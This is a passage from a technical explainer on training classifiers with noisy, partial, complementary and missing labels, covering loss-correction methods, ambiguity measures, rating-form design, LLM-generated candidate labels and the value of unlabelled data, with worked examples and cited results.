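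In practice, forward correction usually trains better. Patrini and colleagues took collections of images with reliable labels and moved labels between similar classes, for example from "truck" to "automobile", so that they knew *T* exactly. This table gives the percentage of test images that networks classified correctly after 60% of the labels in the affected classes had moved:

| Images | No correction | Backward | Forward | Clean labels |
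|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 53.0 | 93.0 | 97.3 | 97.9 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 57.6 | 75.2 | 84.5 | 87.8 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 17.1 | 36.8 | 68.4 | 68.5 |

At 60%, most trucks carry the label "automobile", so a network trained on those labels without correction learns the wrong name. Knowing *T* makes it possible to correct this, and on CIFAR-100 forward correction recovered almost all the accuracy lost to noise. Backward correction was less reliable. When only 20% of the CIFAR-100 labels had been changed, it reached 53.8%, compared with 63.5% for a network with no correction. Because both methods are optimal with unlimited data, Patrini and colleagues doubt that the reason is statistical. They suspect that the inverse produces weights of very different sizes, which makes the loss hard to minimize. One remedy they suggest is to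 mix *T* with the identity matrix before inverting it, which in effect assumes somewhat less noise.

The gains were much smaller on real mistakes than in the artificial tests. Clothing1M contains a million photographs of clothes with unreliable labels. Patrini and colleagues derived *T* from 50,000 images that had both an unreliable and a curated label. Accuracy was 68.9% without correction, 69.1% with backward correction and 69.8% with forward correction. Further training on the 50,000 curated labels raised accuracy to 80.4%, compared with 75.2% for a network that saw only the curated labels. Part of the reason for the smaller gains may be that real mistakes depend on the picture as well as the class.

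### Losses that fall forever, and networks that memorize

Because backward correction uses negative weights, a classifier can lower its loss without limit by giving the rater's label a probability ever closer to 1. Suppose the rater has marked an answer "flawed", and the classifier gives "flawed" the probability *q*. The corrected logarithmic loss is −1.5 log *q* + 0.5 log(1 − *q*), which is −2.3 at *q* = 0.99 and −4.6 at *q* = 0.9999.

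Averaged over many labels for similar answers, the loss can't fall below zero, because its expected value equals the clean loss, which is never negative. If the network were extremely confident that those answers were incorrect, any recorded as "correct" would add a very large loss. But most datasets contain one label per answer, and a large neural network can fit each answer separately. It can then push the training loss towards minus infinity by assigning ever higher probability to labels that may be wrong.

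Van Rooyen and Williamson show that a large family of losses, including the logarithmic loss, stays convex after correction if one chooses *R* and the form of the classifier's output suitably. Convexity keeps training from getting stuck in a local minimum that is not global, but it does not help here because a convex function can still slope downwards forever.

There are several ways to put a floor under the loss:

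- *Switch to a bounded loss.* Perelló-Nieto and colleagues used the squared difference between the output probabilities and the target. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so a finite weight can't make this loss arbitrarily negative.
- *Reverse the step.* When the estimated loss for some class turns negative, which a true average could not do, the training algorithm moves uphill. This sets a floor, but the minimum may no longer lie at the true class probabilities.
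- *Penalize extreme scores.* A network computes a raw score for each class before it converts the scores to probabilities. Yoshida and colleagues add a penalty of (*k*/2) Σ |score|^*a*, with *a* greater than 1, which eventually outgrows any gain from the negative weights. The minimum still identifies the true class probabilities, provided one adjusts the conversion. With squared scores, each probability is the usual one plus *k* times the score.

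Yoshida and colleagues compared backward correction alone with the last two remedies, using complementary labels, each ruling out one randomly chosen wrong class. On CIFAR-10, a standard network reached 29% accuracy with backward correction alone, 34% with reversed steps and 50% with penalized scores. For a simple linear classifier on MNIST, ordinary limits on the size of the weights almost closed the gap, so the danger grows with the flexibility of the model.

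The forward-corrected loss is already bounded below by zero, because −log of a probability is never negative, but this doesn't prevent memorization. In *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*, Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026) used forward correction with the exact matrix and kept training. Accuracy peaked early, then fell to the level of a network trained without correction.

The two-button example shows why. If the network can fit each answer separately, then for an answer marked "flawed" it maximizes 0.7*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*), where *q* is its probability of "flawed", by setting *q* = 1. For an answer marked "correct", the best value is *q* = 0. A network that fits every record perfectly therefore reproduces the rater's labels, including the mistakes, with complete certainty. In general, it chooses the class with the largest entry in the observed label's row of *T*. That class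 can differ from the recorded label when two classes swap labels. In the CIFAR-10 test by Patrini and colleagues, 60% of cats were labeled "dog" and 60% of dogs "cat", so the network would classify an image labeled "dog" as a cat and be right more often than the recorded label. In such cases, memorization need not erase the whole benefit.

Researchers had often blamed the disappointing results of these methods on poor estimates of *T*. Feng and colleagues' experiment is strong evidence that this is not the only explanation. The guarantees concern expected loss, and a network that memorizes a finite sample is no longer minimizing anything close to it. Stopping training at the early peak is an obvious precaution, and the corrected error rate on fresh noisy labels can be used to find that peak.

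### Matrices that cannot be undone

Now suppose the rater can see that an answer is flawed but can't judge how badly, and records "minor error" 80% of the time and "serious error" 20% of the time, whatever the true severity. The mixing matrix then has identical columns for minor and serious errors. It has no left inverse, because a left inverse would have to map the same column to both "certainly minor" and "certainly serious". For example, class probabilities of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.7, 0, 0.3) both produce records of (0.7, 0.24, 0.06), so the true probabilities can't be recovered from the records.

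The combined probability of a flaw, 0.3, can still be recovered. More generally, a weighted sum of class probabilities can be recovered for every η exactly when its weights are a linear combination of the rows of *T*. Here, a loss can be corrected if and only if it treats minor and serious errors alike. The company could merge the two classes or get a different rater for the flawed answers.

The class proportions can be impossible to recover even when all the columns differ. Suppose a rater records half of the serious errors as "correct" and the other half as "minor error", but gets the other classes right. The three columns are distinct, but a group of answers that are all serious errors gives the same distribution of records as an even mixture of correct answers and minor errors. This problem always occurs when a form has fewer possible records than there are classes.

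When the mixing matrix is close to one for which no *R* exists, the entries of *R* are large. For symmetric noise with three classes, a 20% error rate gives weights of 1.29 on the recorded class and −0.14 on each of the others. At 60% the weights are 7 and −3, so a single record can change the average a lot. At two thirds, the labels carry no information and *R* doesn't exist.

### Probabilities, rankings and the top class

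Not every use needs the class probabilities. A company that sends the most suspicious answers to a specialist needs to know how likely each flaw is. One that only files answers under a heading needs the most probable class. Cid-Sueiro and colleagues accordingly distinguish three kinds of loss by what their minimum gives:

- A *proper* loss gives the class probabilities themselves.
- A *ranking-calibrated* loss gives scores that put the classes in the right order.
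- A *classification-calibrated* loss gives scores whose largest entry belongs to the most probable class.

For losses built from virtual labels, they found the exact condition on the matrix in each case. Let *Y* be the matrix with the virtual labels as its columns. On average, the loss for class *j* receives the weight (*YT*η)_j. If *YT* = λ*I* for some positive λ, these weights are proportional to η and the loss is proper. For ranking, *YT* may also equal λ*I* plus a matrix whose rows are all identical. The extra matrix adds the same amount to every class's weight, which distorts the probabilities but keeps their order. For these losses, finding the top class requires the same condition as ranking, even though it is a weaker goal.

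Symmetric noise meets the condition without any correction. The matrix with 0.8 on the diagonal and 0.1 elsewhere is 0.7*I* plus a matrix of 0.1s, so the symmetric rater's records keep the classes in order. Simple counting also works for the rater who ticks the true class 90% of the time and each wrong class 30% of the time. Class *j* receives a tick with probability 0.3 + 0.6η_j, so the class with the most ticks is the most probable one. Using this method requires knowing only that the rater ticks the true class more often than any given wrong one, not the rates themselves.

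Asymmetric noise can change which class appears most likely. Suppose each answer in a set has a 55% chance of being flawed, and a rater passes 30% of flawed answers but never marks a correct one as flawed. The rater then labels 0.7 × 55% = 38.5% of the answers "flawed" and 61.5% "correct". A classifier trained on these labels without correction calls all of the answers correct and is wrong 55% of the time. It makes the same mistake whenever the true probability of a flaw is between 50% and 71%, because the rater labels most answers "flawed" only when that probability is above 71%.

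Natarajan and colleagues prove that moving the cut-off is enough to fix this, without inverting the matrix. Here, that means predicting "flawed" whenever its observed probability exceeds 0.35 instead of 0.5. Weighting "flawed" records by 0.65 and "correct" ones by 0.35 in training has the same effect. On an artificial dataset, their methods stayed above 88% accuracy with 40% of the labels corrupted.

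The same weights follow from the backward correction. In this example, the virtual label for "flawed" is (1.43, −0.43). Adding 0.43 to both entries gives (1.86, 0), while the label for "correct" stays at (0, 1). The resulting weights, 1.86 and 1, are in the same ratio as 0.65 and 0.35. Removing the negative weight stops the loss from falling without limit, but the classifier now outputs 0.54 for "flawed" instead of 0.55. This distortion is small here but larger elsewhere, so it is safe to rank examples by these outputs but not to read them as probabilities.

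Correction improves the choice of top class only where noise has changed it, so ignoring the noise is sometimes reasonable. *Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) measures the share, κ, of the top class's lead over its rivals that survives in the observed labels. If the clean probabilities are (0, 1, 0) and the observed ones are (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), the lead over the nearest rival shrinks from 1 to 0.3, so κ is 0.3. Where the top class has changed, κ is zero. The paper proves that, without further knowledge of the noise, no method can do much better in the worst case than ordinary training that ignores it. A linear classifier trained this way, on features that a network had learned without labels, set a record on a benchmark of human labelling errors. Correction is still useful to someone who knows *T*, because they have the further knowledge that the proof rules out and can repair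 the regions where κ is zero.

### The cost in data

Even with a perfect correction, learning from noisy labels takes more labels than learning from clean ones. Van Rooyen and Williamson give a lower bound on this increase in terms of the *contraction coefficient* α(*T*), the largest total variation distance between two columns of *T*. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, so in the two-button example α is (|0.7 − 0.1| + |0.3 − 0.9|)/2 = 0.6.

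Their argument starts with two possible worlds that call for different classifiers. If a single clean label separates the worlds by a distance *d*, then *n* independent labels separate them by at most *nd*. Passing the labels through *T* shrinks *d* to at most α*d*, so *n* corrupted labels separate the worlds by at most α*nd*, the same limit as for α*n* clean labels. By this measure, 1,000 of the rater's labels are worth at most 600 clean ones, and the company needs at least 1.67 times as many labels as it would if they were clean.

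The bound from above comes from the corrected loss. If a learner picks the classifier with the lowest average corrected loss from a list of *N* candidates, its expected loss exceeds that of the best candidate by at most

‖ℓ_R‖ √(2 log *N* / *n*),

where ‖ℓ_R‖ is the largest absolute value the corrected loss can take. With a plain loss of 1 for a wrong class, the clean value is 1 and the corrected one is 1.5, the charge for predicting "correct" when the rater recorded "flawed". The same guarantee therefore requires 1.5² = 2.25 times as many labels.

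Van Rooyen and Williamson don't know whether the gap between the bounds comes from the upper or the lower one. Part of it arises because α depends on the two classes that the rater separates best, while *R* has to separate every pair. The rater who marks half of the serious errors as minor never confuses correct answers with minor errors, so α is 1 and the lower bound implies no need for extra labels. But the corrected loss can reach 2, so the same guarantee takes four times as many labels.

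The factor can also fall outside the range from 1.67 to 2.25. Suppose the company wants to know whether 55% or 45% of some group of answers is flawed. In the two-button rater's records, these become 43% and 37%, so a gap of 10 points shrinks to 6. The number of labels needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so it rises by a factor of about 2.8. The 2.25 figure is lower because it compares two guarantees, neither of which is tight. The error in Zhu and colleagues' bounds scales as 1/(κ√*n*), and κ equals α for symmetric noise with two classes, so the number of labels again scales as 1/α². For two-class problems with many close calls, 1/α² is the safer figure to plan with.

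Van Rooyen and Williamson derive a rule for spending a labelling budget from each bound. The rule from the upper bound ranks sources by price times ‖ℓ_R‖², lowest first, and the rule from the lower bound ranks them by α per dollar, highest first. Under either rule, the buyer gets as many labels as possible from the best source before moving to the next.

Suppose the two-button rater charges $1 per label and a specialist who is always right charges $2. The upper-bound rule selects the specialist, whose score of 2 is lower than the rater's 2.25. The lower-bound rule selects the rater, who scores 0.6 per dollar to the specialist's 0.5. The rules lead to different choices whenever the specialist costs between 1.67 and 2.25 times as much as the rater. On the close calls between 45% and 55%, where the rater's labels are worth less than either bound implies, the specialist is worth up to about $2.80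 per label.

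## Superset and partial labels: learning from sets of candidates

Suppose a group of answers look alike to the classifier and all contain a minor error. A rater gives each answer a set of candidate labels that always includes the true class and includes each wrong class with probability 0.3. Some sets contain only "minor error", while others also contain "correct" or "serious error". "Minor error" appears in every set, and the other two labels each appear in about 30% of them. A single set with two labels leaves the class of its answer ambiguous, but a hundred such sets are enough to identify the class the group shares. The learner can do this without knowing the mixing matrix, as long as it can recognise which answers are alike and the wrong candidates vary from one answer to the next.

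### The ambiguity degree

Cour, Sapp and Taskar introduced a measure of how far the wrong candidates fail to vary. The *ambiguity degree* γ is the highest probability, over all examples and all wrong classes, that a particular wrong class accompanies the truth:

γ = sup P(*j* ∈ *S* | *x*, *y*), over every (*x*, *y*) that can occur and every class *j* ≠ *y*,

where *S* is the recorded set. For the rater above, γ is 0.3.

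Liu and Dietterich (2014), in *Learnability of the Superset Label Learning Problem*, studied a learner that picks the classifier with the fewest *superset errors*, which are predictions outside the recorded set. When a classifier gets an example wrong, its predicted class is in the set with probability at most γ, so the mistake is a superset error with probability at least 1 − γ. With γ = 0.3, at least 70% of mistakes are superset errors, so a classifier that makes many mistakes will soon produce superset errors that reveal them.

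Their bound assumes that one of the available classifiers is always right. The learner then gets its error rate below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, once the number of examples exceeds

*n*₀ = (4/θε) · [ *d* (log 4*d* + 2 log *k* + log(1/θε)) + log(1/δ) + 1 ], where θ = log(2/(1 + γ)).

Here *d* is the Natarajan dimension, which measures how many different labellings the available classifiers can produce. The ambiguity degree γ enters only through θ. The proof pairs each training example with an imaginary test example and swaps the two at random. A misclassified example lands in the test half with probability ½, where the error goes undetected. If it lands in the training half, the error goes undetected only when the candidate set includes the classifier's wrong label, which happens with probability at most γ. The total probability that the error goes undetected is therefore at most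 (1 + γ)/2, and θ is minus the logarithm of this value.

| γ | θ | Leading factor 1/θ, relative to γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.431 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.288 | 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.051 | 13.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 138 |

At γ = 0, the formula is the ordinary bound for learning from clean labels. When γ is near 1, θ is close to (1 − γ)/2, so halving 1 − γ roughly doubles the number of examples.

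At γ = 1 the bound is infinite. Suppose the rater records "minor or serious error" for every serious error. A classifier that labels them all minor never commits a superset error on them, so no amount of data will make this learner reject it. Liu and Dietterich prove that learning fails in this way whenever some available classifier makes mistakes but no superset errors. If no available classifier confuses the two classes, γ = 1 does no harm.

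Someone who knows the mixing matrix may also be able to work out the true shares of the two classes, unless the matrix's columns for those classes are identical. For example, if the same rater records half of the minor errors as "minor error" alone, doubling the share of those records gives the true share of minor errors.

A low γ is not enough when the features leave the class uncertain. Suppose that among answers with the same features, 60% contain a serious error and 40% a minor one. The rater adds "minor error" to 90% of the sets for serious errors and adds nothing to the sets for minor ones. "Minor error" then appears in 94% of the sets and "serious error" in 60%. A learner that minimizes superset errors predicts "minor error" for all of these answers and is wrong 60% of the time, even though γ is below 1. To do better, it has to assume something about how the sets arise.

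### From averaging to identification

The simplest method, *averaging*, gives every candidate in a set equal weight. "Correct or minor error" becomes the target (0.5, 0.5, 0), and training then proceeds as usual. For the rater with γ = 0.3, the true class receives an average weight of 0.73 and each wrong class 0.135. Class probabilities of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) become about (0.55, 0.25, 0.19), which is flatter but in the same order. Averaging relies on the wrong classes joining the sets about equally often. For the rater who keeps adding "minor error" to serious errors, it gives "minor error" a weight of 0.67 and picks the wrong class.

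*Progressive identification* uses averaging only as a starting point. Jiaqi Lv and co-authors introduced its best-known version, PRODEN, in 2020. Like expectation-maximisation, PRODEN alternates between training the classifier on the current targets and getting new targets by rescaling the classifier's output within each recorded set, but its rounds of training are shorter.

In the group where every answer contains a minor error, averaging gives "minor error" a probability of 73%. The set "correct or minor error" then gets a target of 84% for "minor error" instead of 50%. If the classifier fits the new targets exactly, its output for "minor error" rises to 91%, then 97%, then 99%.

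*Learning with Proper Partial Labels* (Wu, Lv and Sugiyama, 2021) argues that the short rounds help because a classifier trained to convergence in each round would fit the crude starting targets too closely. PRODEN was motivated by the idea that the true label is the candidate with the lowest loss, but this idea supports a proof only when the features fully determine the class.

*Risk-consistent estimators* start from the clean risk and rewrite it as an average over recorded sets. Wu and colleagues show that

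R(*f*) = E[ Σ_{j∈S} ( η_j(*x*) / Σ_{k∈S} η_k(*x*) ) · ℓ(*j*, *f*(*x*)) ]

if, as the rescaling requires, the rater is equally likely to record a set whichever of its members is true. They call such labels *proper*, a different use of the word from "proper loss". The condition holds for a rater who adds every wrong class with equal probability, and for one who is equally likely to record any set containing the truth. It also allows the rater to hedge more on some examples than on others. An earlier model, which Liu and Dietterich, in *A Conditional Multinomial Mixture Model for Superset Label Learning*, fitted by maximum likelihood, didn't allow this. The rater who keeps adding "minor error" to serious ones violates the condition.

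The weights in the formula depend on η, which the learner is trying to estimate. Wu and colleagues substitute the classifier's current output for η, which gives the same algorithm as PRODEN. Their result therefore justifies an existing method under a much weaker assumption, but only to the extent that the classifier's output is close to η. A network that memorizes its training data can also bring this loss to zero by converging on any one candidate in each set, even an incorrect one.

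### Exclusions from narrow experts

Complementary labels, which rule out one class, are proper if the rater is equally likely to name any wrong class. There is then also an unbiased loss that doesn't require η. For an excluded class *c* it is

Σ_{j≠c} ℓ(*j*, *f*) − (*k* − 2) ℓ(*c*, *f*).

With three classes, the weights are 1 on each remaining class and −1 on the excluded one, as in the virtual labels for ticked pairs. With ten classes, the excluded class gets a weight of −8, which makes the trouble with negative weights worse. Uniform exclusion is also a strong assumption. In their survey chapter, Wang and colleagues replace it with the "selected completely at random" assumption, which lets each class have its own rate of exclusion, provided the rate is the same for all examples outside that class.

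*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) applies the idea to questions that no single expert can answer. A cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be sure that the problem isn't the heart. Each of the *k* options belongs to one specialist's field, and the organiser picks a specialist at random and asks whether the answer lies in that field. A "yes" gives an ordinary label and a "no" gives a complementary one. Picking the specialist at random ensures that each wrong option is equally likely to be excluded.

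These exclusions are enough to estimate a model's accuracy *A*. When the model is wrong, its answer matches the excluded option with probability 1/(*k* − 1). If *q* is the share of questions on which the model avoids the excluded option, then

*A* = (*k* − 1)*q* − (*k* − 2).

With four options (*k* = 4), a model that avoids the excluded option 90% of the time is right on 70% of questions (*A* = 0.7). Matching the precision of one ordinary label takes 1 + (*k* − 2)/*A* exclusions, which is about 3.9 here. A thousand questions would yield about 250 ordinary labels and 750 exclusions, and the exclusions would add as much precision as about 194 more ordinary labels.

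Matching one ordinary label takes many more exclusions when there are many options and the model is weak. On a set of Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, where accuracy was around 20%, the formula gives about 70 exclusions per ordinary label. Yin and colleagues had 15, and the standard error was 16 points, compared with 7 for the ordinary labels alone. On medical abstracts, combining the two kinds of label reduced the standard error from 0.96 points to 0.73.

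Yin and colleagues also used the estimated accuracy to guide an automatic search for better language-model workflows. The resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks. But in all these experiments the team generated the exclusions from known answers, so the results confirm the statistics but provide no evidence on how often a real specialist wrongly rules out the right option. The protocol also needs a fixed list of options, which many open-ended tasks lack.

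### When the set omits the truth

With superset labels, the true class can never cause a superset error. Once sets may omit the truth, even a perfect classifier commits some, and the learner can only look for the class that appears most often. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning From Biased Soft Labels*, define the *unreliability degree* Δ as the probability that the set omits the true class. They give the condition for learning by minimizing superset errors as

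Δ + γ < 1.

The true class appears with probability 1 − Δ and any given wrong class with probability at most γ, so the condition means that the true class appears more often than any wrong one. A rater who omits the true class 10% of the time and adds each wrong class 30% of the time easily satisfies it. Yuan and colleagues use a stricter condition, γ < 1 − Δ/(1 − Δ), to guarantee that the best classifier on the recorded labels is also the best on clean ones. With Δ = 0.4 and γ = 0.5, the first condition holds and the second fails.

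Δ is an average over all examples, so it can be small even when one kind of answer is always mislabeled. Suppose 10% of answers contain a serious error, and the rater records half of these as "correct" and half as "minor error" but labels everything else correctly. Then Δ is 0.1 and γ is 0.5, so the condition that their sum be below 1 is easily met. Yet "serious error" never appears in the records, so a learner that minimizes superset errors will never predict it. The condition is safe only if it holds separately for each kind of answer.

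Yuan and colleagues tested the idea on *soft labels*, which spread weight over several classes. They trained a teacher network to rank the true class among its top few guesses but not first. The teacher's first guess was right less than 30% of the time, yet student networks trained on its labels reached what the paper calls adequate performance. A labeller's accuracy can therefore be a poor measure of how useful its labels are for training.

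Progressive identification rules out every class outside the candidate set, including the true class when a rater omits it. If these omissions are random, the damage can be modest. For the rater who omits the true class 10% of the time, the probability of "minor error" in the uniform group levels off at 92% instead of approaching 100%. A large network that memorizes the faulty sets can do worse.

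### Guess, set or skip

Designers of rating forms have to decide what an unsure rater should do. Suppose a rater choosing among three classes knows the right one half the time and otherwise narrows the choice to the right one and one of the other two, each equally likely. The table compares three instructions for this rater, using the contraction coefficient α from the analysis of data requirements. The last column shows how many labels are needed, relative to clean labels, to estimate the proportions of minor and serious errors in a group known to contain only those two, in roughly equal numbers.

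| When unsure | Records for a minor error | α | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record both | "minor" 50%, "correct or minor" 25%, "minor or serious" 25% | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| Guess | "minor" 75%, "correct" 12.5%, "serious" 12.5% | 0.625 | 2.24 |
| Skip | "minor" 50%, blank 50% | 0.5 | 2 |

Recording the set is best on both measures and for any other use of the labels, because anyone who has the sets can turn them into guesses by tossing a coin for each pair, or into skips by erasing the pairs. Neither step can be reversed. After a forced guess, half of the "minor error" records come from cases where the rater knew the class, a quarter from lucky guesses and a quarter from unlucky ones (if the classes are equally common), and they all look the same. After a skip, the record no longer shows which class the rater had ruled out.

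Neither guessing nor skipping is always better. If the learner has only one label, a guess is more useful than a possible blank, as α indicates. Skipping can be better when there are many similar answers, because every remaining label is correct and can be treated as such. This assumes that the rater skips equally often whatever the true class.

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) formalize the information lost when human raters, whose ratings are used to check language models that act as judges, must pick a single option. In their model, a further matrix converts the rater's set of options into a forced choice. They prove that the distribution of sets can't be recovered from the choices unless the form has an option for every possible set. A yes/no form would need a "maybe" button. In their simulations, one rating per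 item on a complete form was as useful for selecting a judge as three forced choices. A rater in their setting may tick two options because both are reasonable, in which case there is no single true class, and a method that picks one would erase a real ambiguity.

Sets take longer to fill in, so they may cost more. When sources are ranked by α per dollar, a set is worth up to 20% more than a forced guess, and up to 68% more for the even split in the table. On both measures, a set is worth up to 50% more than a label from a rater who skips.

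The advantage depends on the wrong candidate being random. If the rater always hesitates between "minor" and "serious" when an answer is flawed, the pair shows only that the answer is flawed. The α for separating those two classes is then 0.5 under all three instructions.

Letting raters hedge can also make them less careful. A rater who ticks all three classes when unsure provides no more information than one who leaves the item blank. A rater who could have worked out the answer may also stop at two candidates. If the share of single labels falls from a half to a quarter, the α of the sets drops to 0.625, the same as for forced guesses from the more careful rater. Paying more for smaller sets would discourage this, but it would also encourage raters to leave out classes they haven't ruled out.

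### PLENCH: tests on real candidate sets

The best evidence on how people fill in such a form comes from Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Partial-Label Learning Algorithms*. They showed each of the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10 to ten workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who could tick several classes per image. The 502,190 sets they collected contain an average of 1.4 labels each and often omit the true class, so the workers' main error was ticking too few classes. Wang and colleagues don't establish why, but one possible reason is that ticking a single class takes the fewest clicks.

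They made two datasets from these sets. One combines all ten workers' ticks for each image, and the other keeps only the largest set from any one worker. The combined sets contain more wrong classes but omit the true class less often. These two datasets and nine existing ones make up PLENCH, a benchmark on which Wang and colleagues compared 27 algorithms. The existing datasets cover naming faces in news photographs, recognising birdsong and objects, classifying web images, and tagging parts of speech in three languages.

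The benchmark addresses a problem with how researchers choose an algorithm's settings, such as its learning rate. Most papers choose them by accuracy on a set of clean labels, which the problem is supposed to rule out. When Wang and colleagues did have clean labels, many algorithms gained more from training on them than from using them to choose settings. They propose two substitutes that need only candidate sets:

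- The *covering rate* is the share of held-out examples for which the predicted class is in the recorded set. It exceeds accuracy by at most γ times the error rate, so for a classifier with 80% accuracy and γ = 0.3 the excess is at most 6 points. If all wrong classes join the sets with equal probability, it also ranks classifiers correctly.
- The *approximated accuracy* gives partial credit for a prediction inside the set, equal to the classifier's own rescaled probability for that class. It is right on average if the labels are proper and the classifier's probabilities are accurate.

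On the photographs, the covering rate worked better than the approximated accuracy for choosing settings. With PRODEN on the data with the largest candidate sets, it led to 75.0% accuracy, compared with 68.5% for the approximated accuracy and 76.9% for selection with the true labels. The next table shows the percentage of test images that a standard network classified correctly, with settings chosen by covering rate.

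| Method | Year | Combined sets | Largest set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward correction | 2018 | 81.2 | 70.0 |
| Unbiased complementary loss with reversed steps | 2019 | 37.8 | 33.9 |
| PRODEN | 2020 | 86.0 | 75.0 |
| PiCO | 2022 | 79.2 | 74.1 |
| Averaging with a bounded loss | 2024 | 74.2 | 75.2 |
| DIRK | 2024 | 85.9 | 80.3 |
| PiCO+ | 2024 | 60.1 | 61.6 |

PRODEN, one of the simplest methods, matched or beat most of its more complicated successors. DIRK did clearly better on the data with the largest candidate sets, but with a different network design it fell behind PRODEN on both datasets. PiCO+ was designed for candidate sets that omit the true label, but it still did poorly on them. Wang and colleagues found that no algorithm was best in every case. They also cite two earlier papers that ranked the same algorithms differently on the same data, which suggests that some of the reported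 progress came from differences in experimental settings.

### Language models that list candidates

Language models now do much of the labelling that crowd workers used to do, and they can also produce candidate sets. In *Prompt Candidates, then Distill*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) prompted GPT-3.5 to list every plausible class for short texts, then trained a much smaller language model on the sets. On TREC, a collection of questions sorted into six types by what they ask about, GPT-3.5's single labels were right 71% of the time. Its candidate sets contained the right label 89% of the time and averaged only 1.7 labels.

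The small model trained on these sets reached 87.8% accuracy on new questions, compared with 82.3% for the best single-label method and 97.8% for training on human labels. On the other five datasets, the gain over the best single-label method was at most about 2 points. Prompting for extra labels only if the model was unsure produced 1.07 labels per question and did slightly better on some datasets. Larger sets are more likely to contain the correct label but make it harder to pick out.

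Xia and colleagues also compare averaging with progressive identification on the same sets. On TREC, averaging gave 82.5% accuracy, and rescaling by the small model's own predictions raised this to 85.5%. To deal with sets that omit the true label, they set aside examples where the small model's top prediction was outside the set, which raised accuracy to 86.6%. If the small model later became very confident about such an example, they used its prediction as the label. This and other refinements produced the rest of the gain.

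Asking GPT-3.5 to choose from its own candidates helped much less. On the TREC training questions, its choices were 71% correct, which was no better than its original single labels. The small model's choices were 80% correct. GPT-3.5 judged each question separately, whereas the small model could learn from which labels recurred across similar questions. Current models are far stronger than GPT-3.5, so this method may improve their labels less on easy tasks.

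*Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (2025) is more cautious at the start of training, when a classifier's predictions are least reliable. It trains first on examples with a single undisputed label. It then raises a candidate label's weight each time the classifier predicts that label, and randomly draws one label per example according to these weights.

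Better starting features make it easier to recognise which examples are alike. *Tuning the Right Foundation Models is What you Need* (2025) applied 13 candidate-set methods to models pretrained on large numbers of images and captions, and these models clearly outperformed earlier networks. They may still miss the fine distinctions between similar classes, which are often the ones annotators are unsure about. *Holistic Optimal Label Selection for Robust Prompt Learning under Partial Labels* (2026) adjusts only a few inputs to such a model, and chooses labels for a whole batch at once so that the classes are about equally common. That assumption suits balanced image collections, but with a rater's records it would label too many answers "serious error" if serious errors are rare.

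## Missing labels and unlabelled data

Suppose a rater skips 80% of answers, whatever their class, and labels the rest correctly. With its row for "no label", the mixing matrix is:

| Observed label | True: correct | minor | serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| "correct" | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| "minor error" | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| "serious error" | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| no label | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

*Semi-supervised learning* tries to use unlabelled examples as well as labelled ones. Unlabelled examples usually cost almost nothing to collect, so even a small benefit from each would be worthwhile.

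### The worst case

Any two columns of this matrix are 0.2 apart, so α is 0.2 and 1,000 records are worth at most 200 clean labels. A learner that discards the blanks still has about that many. Van Rooyen and Williamson conclude that unlabelled data do not help in general. Their bound compares worlds where the same answers occur equally often and only the labels differ. The blanks look the same in all of these worlds, so a learner can't use them to tell which one is real.

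Ben-David, Lu and Pál (2008), in *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*, gave the learner perfect knowledge of how often each example occurs, which is more than any number of unlabelled examples could provide. In their simplest problem, each example is a point on a line, and every point up to some unknown cut-off belongs to one class. For instance, all answers up to a certain length might be correct and all longer ones flawed. A learner without this knowledge can put the cut-off at the longest answer labelled correct, and needs at most ln(1/δ)/ε labels to get an error rate below ε with probability 1 − δ. A learner that knows the distribution can put the cut-off at the median length of the answers between the longest one labelled correct and the shortest one labelled flawed, and needs at most (ln(1/δ) + ln 2)/(2ε) labels. With ε and δ both at 5%, the bounds are 60 and 37 labels.

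The saving is never much more than a factor of two, even if the lengths form obvious clusters. Stretching the line in the right places spreads any smooth distribution of lengths evenly, and this leaves the problem unchanged because a cut-off depends only on the order of the points. So no smooth distribution is easier than any other.

Knowing the distribution of the examples can reduce the number of labels needed by more than a constant factor, contrary to a conjecture by Ben-David and colleagues. Dughmi and Pour (2026), in *Relatively Smart II*, describe later work on sets of classifiers for which a learner that knows the distribution quickly reaches low error, while any learner without that knowledge does little better than guessing on some distributions. They also study error guarantees that one can check using unlabelled examples alone. If such a guarantee holds for a learner designed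 for one distribution and given *m* labels, they prove that a single general learner can match it, up to a constant factor, with *m* labels and on the order of *m*² unlabelled examples. Without the unlabelled examples, the general learner may need nearly *m*² labels. However, a learner that can only search its classifiers with a standard routine for fitting labelled data may have to run that routine an impractical number of times.

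### Clusters, smoothness and good representations

Unlabelled data become much more useful if the learner can assume something about how labels relate to the examples. The *smoothness* assumption is that similar examples tend to have the same class. The *cluster* assumption is that examples form groups, each dominated by one class, so boundaries between classes should run through regions with few examples. If 90% of a cluster belongs to one class, a majority vote of five random labels from it identifies that class 99% of the time. The unlabelled examples show where the cluster ends, and the learner can extend the label to all of it.

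Singh, Nowak and Zhu (2008), in *Unlabeled data*, measure the difficulty of such problems by the margin between clusters. If the clusters are separate, a large enough labelled sample is sufficient to identify them, and unlabelled examples are unnecessary. Unlabelled data therefore helps most when labels are scarce and the clusters are too close together for the labelled examples alone to tell them apart.

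The assumption can also mislead. In one example from Ben-David and colleagues, each class follows a bell curve, but one curve is twice as wide as the other. Putting the boundary where examples are rarest gives about a quarter more errors than the best boundary. If two curves of equal width are close enough together, the best boundary is where examples are most common. We can't detect this problem from the unlabelled data, because the assumption concerns labels nobody has seen.

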